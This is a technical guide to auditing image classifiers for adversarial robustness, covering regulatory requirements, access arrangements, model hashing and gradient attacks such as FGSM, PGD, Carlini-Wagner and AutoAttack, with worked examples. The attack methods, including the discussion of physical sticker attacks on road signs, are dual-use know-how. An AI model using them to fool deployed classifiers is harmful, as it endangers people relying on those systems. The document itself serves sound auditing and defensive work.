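Suppose two such classifiers take 64 × 64 colour images, which contain 12,288 values each, and both have g = 2 for a particular image. Classifier A responds weakly to every value, with each |wⱼ| equal to 0.01. Classifier B responds strongly to 16 values, with each |wⱼ| equal to 1.25, and has zero weight on the rest.

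| Budget | Largest fall in g for A | A's answer | Largest fall in g for B | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 1.93 | Right | 0.31 | Right |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 3.86 | Wrong | 0.63 | Right |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.55 | Right | 2.50 | Wrong |

Classifier B is more robust than A at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 but less robust at an L2 budget of 0.5. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the two are equally robust on this image. Real networks are less simple, but they often behave roughly linearly close to a given image, so the choice of norm can also reverse a ranking of real products.

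A developer who can choose the norm and the budget after seeing the scores can pick a combination that the classifier passes. The parties should fix both before anyone runs an attack and record why they chose them. It also helps if the laboratory reports the score at several budgets, since a classifier that scores 60 per cent at 8/255 may score only 5 per cent at 10/255.

Some attacks don't fit any small budget. A sticker that covers 10 × 10 pixels and shifts each of their colour values by 0.8 has an L-infinity size of 0.8, about 25 times the RoadSign budget. Its L2 size is about 14, compared with a usual budget of 0.5. A claim about stickers would instead limit the area the attacker may cover and allow any pattern within it.

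Rotation causes a similar problem. A person hardly notices when a sign tilts by five degrees, but the pixels along its edge change from red to the colour of the background, which is a very large change in value. A sensible budget for rotation is an angle. This is one of the few cases where a laboratory can test nearly every change within the budget, because testing each tenth of a degree from −10 to 10 takes only 201 versions of each image.

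Physical objects are harder still, because someone who alters a real sign does not control the distance, light or camera angle, and a printer may not reproduce the intended colours. The alteration has to work across many different photographs, so the laboratory has to print and photograph it or simulate those conditions. The RoadSign claim instead assumes an attacker who can edit individual colour values after the camera has taken the picture. In a moving car, this attacker is less plausible than someone with a sticker, so a buyer of RoadSign would be wise to commission a second claim about stickers.

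### What Article 15 supplies

The EU's AI Act gives almost none of these details. Article 15, in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires technical solutions to address AI-specific vulnerabilities. These must include, "where appropriate", measures against adversarial examples, described as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article doesn't specify a norm, budget, attack method or pass mark.

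Readers who search the Act for "robustness" may overlook this duty, because it comes under cybersecurity. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page lists adversarial examples and data poisoning as cyber-attacks, and covers errors and faults separately. The summary includes a duty for developers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but mentions no duty to declare accuracy under attack.

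Article 15 also anticipates benchmarks and measurement methods that do not yet exist. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in the provisions, partly to inform the development of those benchmarks and methods.

Others have tried to turn the article into checks for assessors. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, offers yes/no questions on its *Article 15* page, including whether the developer has completed and recorded robustness tests. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists red teaming as the only method under robustness to attacks and includes a check on whether adversarial testing takes place. These checks are useful for finding developers who have done no testing, but a developer who ran one weak attack could truthfully answer yes to both.

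### The standards and the dispute over thresholds

The international series on the robustness of neural networks is ISO/IEC 24029. Tamponi and colleagues describe its parts as they stood in late 2025:

- Part 1 is an overview of assessment methods. It distinguishes statistical methods, which measure how far performance drops, formal methods, which supply proofs under restrictive assumptions, and empirical methods, which rely on experiment and expert judgement.
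- Part 2 covers the formal methods, the kind that produce verified accuracy.
- Part 3, still in preparation at that time, was to cover adversarial robustness and distribution shift, which occurs when the inputs in use differ from those in training.

Europe had adopted only Part 1, which is a technical report and sets no requirements. The part most relevant to an attack audit did not yet exist.

A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, is developing the European standards for the AI Act. The two bodies accepted the Commission's request in May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. By late 2025 the committee had 15 published standards and 25 projects under way, including a "trustworthiness framework" that covers robustness among other qualities, and it expected to finish the requested standards in early 2026. The EU has since cited delays in the standards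 as one reason for postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A standard gives its users a legal presumption of conformity only once the EU's Official Journal lists it, so a developer who relies on one should check for that listing rather than trust a draft or press release.

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that the standards will be detailed enough when they arrive. The Commission's own research centre wants a small number of requirements that apply across all sectors yet are "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" to guide particular uses, which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. They note that the Commission formally requested more, including verifiable specifications, testing procedures and at least a range of technical options for developers to choose from.

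Tamponi and colleagues support their case with two similar-looking medical classifiers. One detects kidney cancer in tissue images, and its researchers tested it with six attacks at three strengths each. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its researchers trained it on images from a hospital in China and tested it on images from the United States, with no attacker involved. Both groups measured how well the classifier separated diseased from healthy cases, with and without the attacks or the change of country. A single pass mark for "robust medical classifiers" would have treated resistance to attack and performance on another country's images as the same property. The paper therefore proposes general standards for principles and vocabulary, separate standards for each domain's risks, and a repository of methods that experts can update faster than a standard.

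Owotogbe and colleagues similarly argue that standards should specify the minimum evidence, how access is disclosed and what reports contain. Each domain would choose its own test methods and thresholds, with reasons for the choice.

Another reason to keep a number out of the Act is that a legal minimum of 55 per cent would mean nothing without a norm, a budget and a required standard of attack, since almost any classifier can reach it if the attack is weak enough. But a developer left to choose the pass mark and the test conditions will be tempted to pick a combination that its product passes. Sector standards would remove that choice. Until they exist, the buyer should set the budget and the pass mark, or ask the laboratory to propose them before seeing the developer's own results.

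### The 2026 study of audit requirements

The advice from Owotogbe and colleagues is part of a larger attempt to work out what any robustness audit should contain. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 papers and drew 43 requirements from them. They asked 128 people who work on AI or study it to rate each requirement from 1 to 5. Comments from two respondents led them to add a 44th requirement, on components from outside suppliers, but nobody has rated it.

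Respondents agreed in about 81 per cent of their ratings, and 72 per cent supported even the least popular requirement. Defining the scope of the claim had 81 per cent support, and having a policy on the auditor's access had 80 per cent. The list is useful for checking a draft contract for gaps.

The study is much weaker as evidence that audits built on its requirements would work. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not show that the requirements improve audits or lead different auditors to the same conclusion. Few people would object to a statement that auditors should check the quality of their data. Most respondents were also fairly new to robustness assessment or auditing. Forty per cent had less than a year's experience, another 41 per cent had one to three years, and only 42 of the 128 reported having taken part in an AI robustness audit or assessment. The literature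 search required words such as "interview" or "survey", which probably excluded many technical papers on attacks. Nobody has yet reported a trial in which some auditors use the requirements and others do not.

### What white-box access must include

Once the parties have agreed on a claim, the laboratory needs access to everything that affects the product's output. Each missing item weakens the audit in a different way.

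| Item | Cost of leaving it out |
|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | The laboratory cannot compute gradients. It has to estimate them from queries, or attack a substitute model and hope that the results carry over. It will probably miss adversarial examples. |
| Preprocessing, such as smoothing, resizing or compression | The laboratory's changes may not survive the missing step, although an attacker who knew about the step could allow for it. |
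| Detectors that reject suspicious inputs | The laboratory cannot search for images that fool the classifier and the detector together. It may also count images that the real product would reject. |
| Thresholds | The laboratory cannot tell which altered images the product would answer and which it would refuse. |
| Sources of randomness | A lucky draw may look like robustness, and the laboratory may be unable to repeat its own result. |
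| Numerical precision | The laboratory may test a more precise version of the network than the one in service, and borderline images may change class between the two. |

Omissions can make the score too low as well as too high. Measured robust accuracy is certain to be no lower than the true figure only if the laboratory attacks the whole product. If it leaves out the detector, it might report adversarial examples that could never succeed in practice, and the developer would have good reason to object.

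If a product uses randomness, the claim must also define what counts as a failure. Suppose the product shifts each image by a few random pixels before classifying it, and an altered image fools it in 7 draws out of 10. This could count as a failure, as seven-tenths of a failure or as something else. The laboratory needs to know how the product draws its random numbers, and must be able to fix them to repeat a test. The attacker in the claim may know the method but not the particular draw, since outsiders usually cannot predict it.

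Precision matters because developers often train a network with 32-bit numbers and then round the weights to 8 bits so that it runs faster on a small device. The output of a rounding step stays flat and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an attack no direction to follow. A laboratory that has both versions can get around this by computing gradients on the 32-bit version and then checking every altered image on the 8-bit one. It also has to save the altered images in the product's real input format. If that format stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, a change of 0.4 to a pixel value is lost when the image is saved.

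If the product sends images to another company's service, the developer may have no weights to provide. Under the 44th requirement of Owotogbe and colleagues, the report should then identify the outside component, discuss how its failure or alteration could affect the result, and state how the lack of access limits the conclusion.

Training data, design documents and the developer's earlier test results are also useful, mainly for deciding where to attack, but the laboratory can compute gradients without them.

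### Access under Annex VII

A private contract can grant all this access on the first day, but a notified body working under the AI Act has to wait longer. According to the European Commission's *Annex 7* page, in a version from April 2026 that predates the Digital Omnibus, the body first examines the technical documentation and may ask the developer for more evidence or further tests. If the developer's tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. It can obtain the trained model and its relevant parameters only where necessary to assess conformity, after all other reasonable means "have been exhausted and have proven to be insufficient". It must give reasons for its request.

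This order suits a body that expects to find most problems on paper, but it is poorly suited to attack testing because gradient attacks need the weights from the start. The body could argue that finding little with query-based attacks does not show what gradient attacks would find, but it may have to run the query-based attacks first to prove this. The provision also refers to models and parameters but not to filters, detectors or thresholds, so a careful body would name those in its request.

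Until harmonised standards or common specifications exist, developers of biometric systems have no alternative to this route.

The Commission has separate rules for its own evaluations of general-purpose AI models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page describes a regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, that covers the technical means of access developers must provide and the protection of confidential information. The regulation does not help a notified body assess a road-sign or face classifier.

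### Black-box or white-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that audits with black-box access alone are not rigorous enough. An auditor who can only submit inputs has to guess which of a vast number to try, and the findings depend on those guesses. The auditor also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the product's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues also point out that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones. Some estimate gradients that an auditor with the weights could compute directly, and others reuse adversarial examples from a different model whose weights are public.

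*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* is a review and an argument rather than an experiment, and much of it concerns language models and methods that an attack audit does not use. Its argument is strongest for images, where pixel values can change by small amounts and gradients work well. Casper and colleagues say that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions, but the same is true of a finite number of gradient attacks. Access to the weights makes a proof possible and allows a much better search.

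*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access and show how the system would behave in practice. White-box work is weaker on the last point, because the copy a laboratory attacks can differ from the product on sale. But the paper leaves open when auditors need more than the minimum, and they clearly do when the claim concerns an attacker who knows the weights. The sensible course is to use both kinds of access. The laboratory computes adversarial examples with the weights and then submits them to the deployed product as an ordinary user would.

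Developers' main objection is secrecy. Weights can be expensive to produce and easy to copy, and anyone who obtains them can attack the product with gradients. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard:

- **Remote access.** This is de facto white-box access, through an interface to the developer's servers. In one version, the auditor develops tests on a mock model and then submits them to run on the real one. The interface needs careful design, because some intermediate results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.
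- **Work on the developer's premises.** The auditor has full access in a secure room. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites.
- **Legal duties.** Contracts bind the auditor to confidentiality, as they do in financial auditing, and the law can add rules on conflicts of interest.

They argue that such measures can reduce the risk of leaks to about the level that developers already accept from their own employees, though they are unsure whether a developer can influence visiting auditors as effectively as it can influence its own staff.

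A closer precedent from security testing is the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which the US and Canadian governments run for encryption products. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory and gives it source code and design documents in confidence. The laboratory reports to the programme, and the public sees a certificate and a product description that omits trade secrets. An attack audit could work the same way, with the laboratory keeping the weights on an isolated computer and deleting them on a date set by contract.

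This arrangement is usually better than remote access for adaptive attacks. An analyst trying to break a defence may rewrite an attack dozens of times in a day, and an interface that permits only approved operations would slow or prevent this work. If the developer insists on such an interface, the laboratory should say so in its report, because readers will otherwise assume it could try whatever it wanted.

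### Tying the tested model to the deployed one

A buyer needs to know that the product in service is the one the laboratory attacked. A version number is weak evidence, because a developer can change the weights and keep the number. A cryptographic hash is much stronger. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, while changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the weights from the string either, so the developer can publish it without revealing the model.

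The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer lists every file that affects the answer, including the weights, the preprocessing code, the detector and the settings that contain the thresholds.
2. The developer computes a hash for each file and puts the hashes in the claim before testing starts. This prevents it from quietly replacing the model after a bad first result.
3. The laboratory recomputes the hashes from the files it receives and prints them in its report.
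4. The buyer recomputes them from the files in the delivered product and compares them with the report.

The developer should hash the files it will deploy. If it sends the laboratory a 32-bit network and later converts that network to 8 bits for use in cars, the hashes will not match, and they should not, because the laboratory has not tested the converted version.

Matching hashes prove that the files are identical, but not that the product loads those files or that different hardware will round the numbers in the same way. The problem is greatest for online services, where the buyer sees only the answers and never receives the files. Some processors can produce a signed statement of which software they have loaded, which helps if the service runs on such hardware. More simply, the laboratory can keep a secret set of ordinary and altered images, record the exact scores that the tested model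 gave them, and submit the images to the live service from time to time. Different scores would reveal a different model or settings. Identical scores would be good evidence of the same model, provided the developer could not recognise the test images and send them to the tested version.

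## Running the gradient attacks and checking the tools

Once the file hashes match, the laboratory can run its attack suite. Gradient attacks differ in the quantity they try to increase, how far they move the input at each step and when they stop. These choices can change a classifier's measured robust accuracy by tens of percentage points. Two programs named after the same attack can also differ greatly in strength.

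### The fast gradient sign method

Every gradient attack needs a loss, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published in 2015. It takes one step:

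x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x))

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss at the input x, and "sign" replaces each gradient entry with +1, −1 or 0. Each input value with a nonzero entry therefore moves by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. If a value leaves the valid range from 0 to 1, the attack moves it back to the nearest limit.

A very small classifier lets a reader do this by hand. Suppose it has three input values, a, b and c, and chooses the first of two classes whenever g = 2a − b + 0.5c is above 0. At the input (0.5, 0.9, 0.4):

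g = 2 × 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3

The classifier chooses the first class, which is correct. The attacker wants g to fall, so −g can serve as the loss. Its gradient is (−2, 1, −0.5), with signs (−1, +1, −1). With a budget of 0.1 per value, the step leads to (0.4, 1.0, 0.3):

g = 2 × 0.4 − 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05

The class flips, and the fall of 0.35 equals 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5), the largest possible within the budget. For a linear classifier like this one, if the FGSM sign step fails, there is therefore no adversarial example within the budget. A neural network's gradient changes from point to point, so a single long step can miss nearby adversarial examples.

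### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, called it the most popular white-box attack of the time. For an L-infinity budget, each step is:

next x = P(x + η × sign(∇L(x)))

The step size η is usually smaller than the budget, and P is the projection, which returns the input to the allowed region. The whole attack runs as follows:

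1. Start at the original input or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient and move every value by η in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project: move any value that is more than ε from its original back to that limit, and do the same for any value outside the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat for a set number of iterations, and stop if the classifier gives a wrong answer.
5. If it never does, restart from another random point.

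An example with a single input value shows how much the settings matter. Suppose x starts at 0.5, the budget is 0.1, and the classifier is right when g = |x − 0.46| − 0.01 is above 0, so it is wrong only between 0.45 and 0.47. FGSM moves x straight to 0.4, where g is 0.05 and the classifier is still right. PGD with steps of 0.02 moves x to 0.48 and then to 0.46, where g is −0.01 and the classifier is wrong.

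PGD with other settings fails on the same input. With steps of 0.1, it keeps alternating between 0.5 and 0.4, because the gradient at 0.4 points back the other way. With ten steps of 0.002, it only reaches 0.48. A laboratory that used either setting would count this input as robust. Restarts can make up for a poor step size, since a run that starts at 0.56 reaches 0.46 with one step of 0.1.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

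FGSM and PGD look for an adversarial example within a fixed budget. The attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017 looks instead for the smallest change that fools the classifier. In its L2 form, and with any wrong answer as the goal, it searches for the δ that minimises:

‖δ‖₂² + c × max(g(x + δ), 0)

Here g is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The first term measures the size of the change, and the second is a penalty that disappears once the classifier's answer is wrong. The number c sets the balance between them. If c is too small, the search finds a small change that leaves the predicted class as it was. If c is very large, the penalty dominates and the search tends to settle on a larger change than necessary. The attack therefore runs several times with different values of c and keeps the smallest change that made the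 classifier wrong.

In the three-value example, c = 0.05 lowers g only from 0.3 to 0.17. At c = 0.115 the search reaches the boundary, where g = 0, at about (0.386, 0.957, 0.371), and any slight push further flips the class. This change has an L2 size of 0.131, compared with 0.173 for the sign step. But it moves the value a by 0.114, more than the L-infinity budget of 0.1, so the result would not count against a claim with that budget. A minimum-change attack therefore has to measure size in the same norm as the claim.

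Minimum-change attacks are practical for an audit because they give a distance for each input, and the laboratory can calculate the measured robust accuracy at every budget from that one list of distances. However, they tend to be slow because they require repeated runs.

### AutoAttack's four parts

When a laboratory tunes PGD for each classifier, the results depend on who did the tuning. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid this. It combines four attacks whose settings stay the same for every classifier, and it has become the standard suite in academic work.

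**APGD with cross-entropy.** APGD, short for Auto-PGD, adjusts its own step size. It first explores the allowed region with steps of twice the budget, which are long enough to cross it. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if it kept the step size at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far and refines it with smaller steps. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 models.

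**Targeted APGD with the difference-of-logits ratio.** Cross-entropy has a weakness that a better step size does not cure. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The probability p is then 0.84, and the loss has a useful gradient. If the developer multiplies all the class scores by 100, every answer stays the same, but p becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. The attack has nothing to follow, which is one form of gradient masking. The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) avoids this by dividing one difference between class scores by another ("logits" is the technical name for class scores):

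DLR = −(correct class score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The DLR is −2/3 both for scores of 3, 1 and 0 and for scores of 300, 100 and 0. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image. This helps when the attack can't reach the most likely wrong class but can reach another.

An auditor should check how many classes the product has. On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class, but on a road-sign classifier with 40 classes they leave 30 wrong classes untargeted. The targeted loss also uses the fourth-highest class score, so it does not work on a malware detector with two classes. The laboratory then has to substitute another loss and report the change.

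**Targeted FAB** (fast adaptive boundary) is a minimum-change attack like Carlini and Wagner's. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it while staying close to the original image. It uses the gradients of the class scores, so it can succeed where the cross-entropy gradient has vanished.

The Square attack changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and keeps the changes that move the classifier closer to a wrong answer. It uses only the class scores, not gradients, so a defence that makes gradients unreliable does not stop it. AutoAttack limits it to 5,000 queries per image.

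The table gives Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 models, as the percentage of test images each model still classified correctly. The L-infinity budget was 8/255, or very slightly less for the level-set and winner-take-all models.

| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD, DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | All four | Developers' own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
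| Training with unlabelled images (2019) | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Neural level sets (2019) | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Bilateral adversarial training (2019) | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |
| k-winners-take-all (2020) | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the winner-take-all model, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square did better than any gradient attack. A laboratory that ran only the cross-entropy attack on the level-set model would have reported almost twice the combined figure.

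AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it. An image with a known adversarial example is not robust, even if the other attacks missed it, so averaging the four results would make no sense. Combining the attacks this way can also give a lower robust accuracy than the best single attack. For a model trained with bilateral adversarial training, 31.19 per cent of images were still classified correctly after FAB alone and 29.35 per cent after all four attacks, because the others broke some images that FAB did not.

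### The 2020 test and the current leaders

When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, they ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from recent leading conferences. Of the 49 models without randomness, 48 scored lower than their developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One classifier of handwritten digits fell from 64.25 per cent to zero. The two figures for the remaining model differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had run a variant of PGD with 180 restarts. AutoAttack also lowered all nine results for classifiers that use randomness, seven of them by more than 10 points.

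The sample was not random, because some researchers did not answer or could not supply a model. Some of the original figures also came from only part of the test set. Small differences therefore mean little, but neither problem can explain a drop of 30 points.

Developers now usually run AutoAttack themselves, so it is less likely to reveal weaknesses they missed. Scores on the public RobustBench leaderboard have risen slowly. The best CIFAR-10 model in the 2020 test had a robust accuracy of 59.53 per cent at a budget of 8/255. In April 2026, the leading model on RobustBench for that budget dated from 2024 and had a measured robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent, with an ordinary accuracy of 93.68 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has similar images but 100 classes, the leading model dates from 2023 and has a robust accuracy of 42.67 per cent.

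*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the top AutoAttack scores for two further tests as of July 2026: 87.28 per cent on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, and 62.12 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Both scores may be somewhat too high because the models use MeanSparse, a technique that adds an operation to a trained network. A MeanSparse model also has the highest AutoAttack score in the CIFAR-10 table at 8/255, 75.28 per cent, but RobustBench ranks it second because an attack adjusted to the added operation reduced its score to 73.10 per cent. A similar attack took 2.5 points off another MeanSparse model on CIFAR-100.

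According to Bunzel, the newest model on the RobustBench leaderboard dates from 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models. The leaderboard also excludes classifiers that use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each input.

These figures help a buyer judge whether a pass mark is realistic. A developer who claims 90 per cent at 8/255 on varied colour photographs is claiming far more than anyone has publicly demonstrated on CIFAR-10, and an auditor should expect to find a mistake. Robustness also tends to reduce ordinary accuracy. Where Bunzel could compare robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture, the robust ones scored on average between 4 and 14 percentage points lower, depending on the test.

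AutoAttack is a minimum test, not a conclusive one, as Croce and Hein themselves say. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that a later attack outperformed it on 16 of 20 defended models.

### What the laboratory should record

Another laboratory can reproduce a robustness score only if it knows the attack's settings. "We ran PGD" could describe any of the three runs in the one-value example, only one of which succeeded.

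| Setting | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Loss | The formula, and whether the attack aims at any wrong class or at particular ones |
| Step size | The starting value and the rule for changing it |
| Iterations | The planned number for each run, and whether the attack stops early |
| Restarts | How many, how the attack picks its starting points, and the random seeds |
| Target classes | How many, and how the attack selects them |
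| Compute | Forward and backward passes per image, hardware, numerical precision and running time |
| Software | The library, its version and any changes to the code |

An auditor with time for only one extra experiment would usually learn more from trying a second loss than from trying a more elaborate step-size rule. Across Croce and Hein's 43 models, average accuracy under APGD was 54.00 per cent with the cross-entropy loss and 48.53 per cent with the DLR loss. Replacing the best version of PGD with APGD, with the same loss, lowered average accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

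Restarts can matter just as much on an unusual model. The winner-take-all model scored 18.50 per cent under AutoAttack's standard settings. RobustBench now lists it at 7.40 per cent, after one restart of APGD and 30 restarts of Square.

The number of iterations alone is a poor measure of effort, because some attacks need several forward and backward passes per iteration. A forward pass computes the network's answer, and a backward pass computes the gradient. AutoAttack's three gradient attacks together use up to 1,900 iterations per image: 100 for the cross-entropy run and 900 for each of the two targeted attacks. The 2,000 images in the RoadSign claim therefore need up to 3.8 million iterations, plus 10 million queries for Square. The real total is lower if the laboratory skips the remaining attacks on an image once one has succeeded.

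Laboratories should also report small departures from a standard suite. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out the FAB attack on the grounds that it is too weak to matter for the models tested, and uses a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its scores are about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's. That difference is harmless in a research paper that discloses both changes, but it could decide whether a product passes.

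### When copies of the same attack disagree

A laboratory rarely writes its attacks from scratch. It downloads a software library, which usually contains a rewritten version of the original attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such versions work by running 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the original researchers' code, on five CIFAR-10 networks. It then tested 35 of the implementations on four ImageNet networks, leaving out some that had done poorly. Most implementations kept their default settings, and each could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

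They scored each implementation by its optimality, which measures how close it comes to the smallest successful changes that anyone found. For each image, they took the smallest change from all the attacks together. They then plotted the share of correct answers against the budget, once for the attack under test and once for these combined best results, and compared the areas under the two curves:

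optimality = (B − A) / (B − A*)

A is the area for the attack under test, and A* is the area for the combined results. The curves stop at the smallest budget at which the network gets no answers right in the combined results. B is that budget multiplied by the network's ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it are 2, 4, 6 and 8, in steps out of 255. Then A* is their average, 5, and B is 1 × 8 = 8. Another attack also fools the network on every image, but needs changes of 2, 6, 8 and 12. The curve stops at 8, so the 12 counts as 8 and A is 6. This attack's optimality is (8 − 6) / (8 − 5), or 67 per cent, although its success rate with no limit on the change is 100 per cent.

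The most striking result was for APGD on CIFAR-10, where the original code had an optimality of 90.9 per cent and the copy in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library, had 26 per cent. Optimality is different from accuracy or success rate, and ART's copy did eventually fool the networks on 98.8 per cent of images. The optimality figures apply only to the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, but *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) repeats them without naming the norm. For L-infinity, the original code had an optimality of 97.5 per cent and ART's copy had 77.5 per cent.

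Cinà, Rony and colleagues traced the L1 gap to a default setting. ART's copy of the attack starts from five random points and the original from one. The extra starts used up the 2,000 passes before the search had tried smaller budgets. In an audit at one fixed budget, with enough computing time, five starts would normally make the attack stronger. The result is therefore good evidence that a default can ruin an attack under different conditions, but it does little to show that ART's code is faulty.

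An attack's original code is not always the best choice for a laboratory. In AttackBench's ImageNet tests, the original APGD had an L-infinity optimality of 39.1 per cent, while the copy in the AdvLib library had 97 per cent. The original used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used the DLR loss by default, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

Some of the programs also had bugs. One crashed whenever its starting points failed to fool the classifier on every image, and another crashed when an image had a particular label. Errors that don't cause a crash are worse, because the user gets no warning. Many programs return the last point of the search even if an earlier one was better, so the analyst can see a failed attack when the search had found a successful one.

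AttackBench is a limited guide to choosing software. It measures each attack against the best result from the attacks it tested, so its optimality scores do not reveal anything that all of them miss. It covers only gradient attacks on image classifiers. Even the highest-ranked attacks scored below 100 per cent, which supports running several attacks and combining the results.

### Validating the attack software

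The attack software is the laboratory's measuring instrument, so the laboratory has to validate it. Reference models with known weaknesses are easy to find in the lower part of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table.

| Reference model | Ordinary accuracy | Result to expect | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | Anything well above zero means that the attack is not working |
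| Neural level sets | 81.30% | About 40% | Close to 80% means that the suite relies on cross-entropy |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 18.5% or lower | Above 30% means that the suite lacks a strong attack without gradients |
| Small network with a proof of robustness | 44.73% | Between 32.24% and 32.64% | Higher means missed adversarial examples, lower means an error in the test |

The small network is the most valuable of these because it gives a laboratory a rare chance to compare its result with something close to the truth. The network's true robust accuracy lies between its verified accuracy of 32.24 per cent and the 32.64 per cent measured under AutoAttack. If a laboratory measures 30 per cent on the full test set, it has probably exceeded the budget or miscounted. The verified figure comes from software, which can also be wrong. Talluri mentions a study that found bugs in three established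 programs for such proofs.

Laboratories can also make their own reference item from any network by multiplying its class scores by 1,000. This changes none of the network's answers, so its true robust accuracy stays the same, and a sound attack suite should give nearly the same score before and after. A simpler check is to run the attack code on the three-value classifier, where an attack with a budget of 0.1 should succeed and one with a budget of 0.08 should fail.

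People who write attacks have tried them on the public reference models, so success on those models shows only that the software can find familiar weaknesses. A few private models with planted weaknesses, replaced from time to time, would be a harder test.

The laboratory should also draw convergence curves for each product it audits, plotting measured robust accuracy against attack effort. If an attack leaves 66 per cent of answers correct after 50 iterations, 63 per cent after 100, and 62 per cent after both 200 and 400, the curve has flattened and 200 iterations look sufficient. The laboratory should draw a similar curve for restarts.

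APGD needs a separate run for each point on the curve because its step sizes depend on the planned number of iterations. The first 100 iterations of a 400-iteration run therefore differ from a complete 100-iteration run.

A flat curve shows that more of the same attack would not help, but a different attack still might. Croce and Hein saw PGD level off at mediocre results whatever step size they chose, while APGD continued to improve.

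The laboratory should check the altered images with a separate program, preferably one written by a different person. For each image, this program measures the change, confirms that every value is valid and submits the saved file to the complete product. It catches attacks that exceed the permitted change or whose changes are lost when the file is saved. It can't find adversarial examples that the search missed. To look for those, the laboratory can run another library's implementation of the same attack and investigate any large difference in the results.

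### Comparing laboratories

All these checks take place inside one laboratory, whose staff may all overlook the same problem. A proficiency test could expose it. A useful test for attacks on classifiers would have two rounds. In one round, every laboratory runs the same attacks with the same settings. A laboratory that reports 70 per cent when the others report 62 probably has a fault in its software. In the other round, each laboratory attacks the classifier however it likes within a fixed time, which tests the skill of its analysts.

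Organisers of proficiency tests commonly compare each result with a value that most participants agree on, but this method would not suit the free round. If three laboratories reported 62, 61 and 54 per cent, organisers would mark the last as the outlier, although it may have done the best work.

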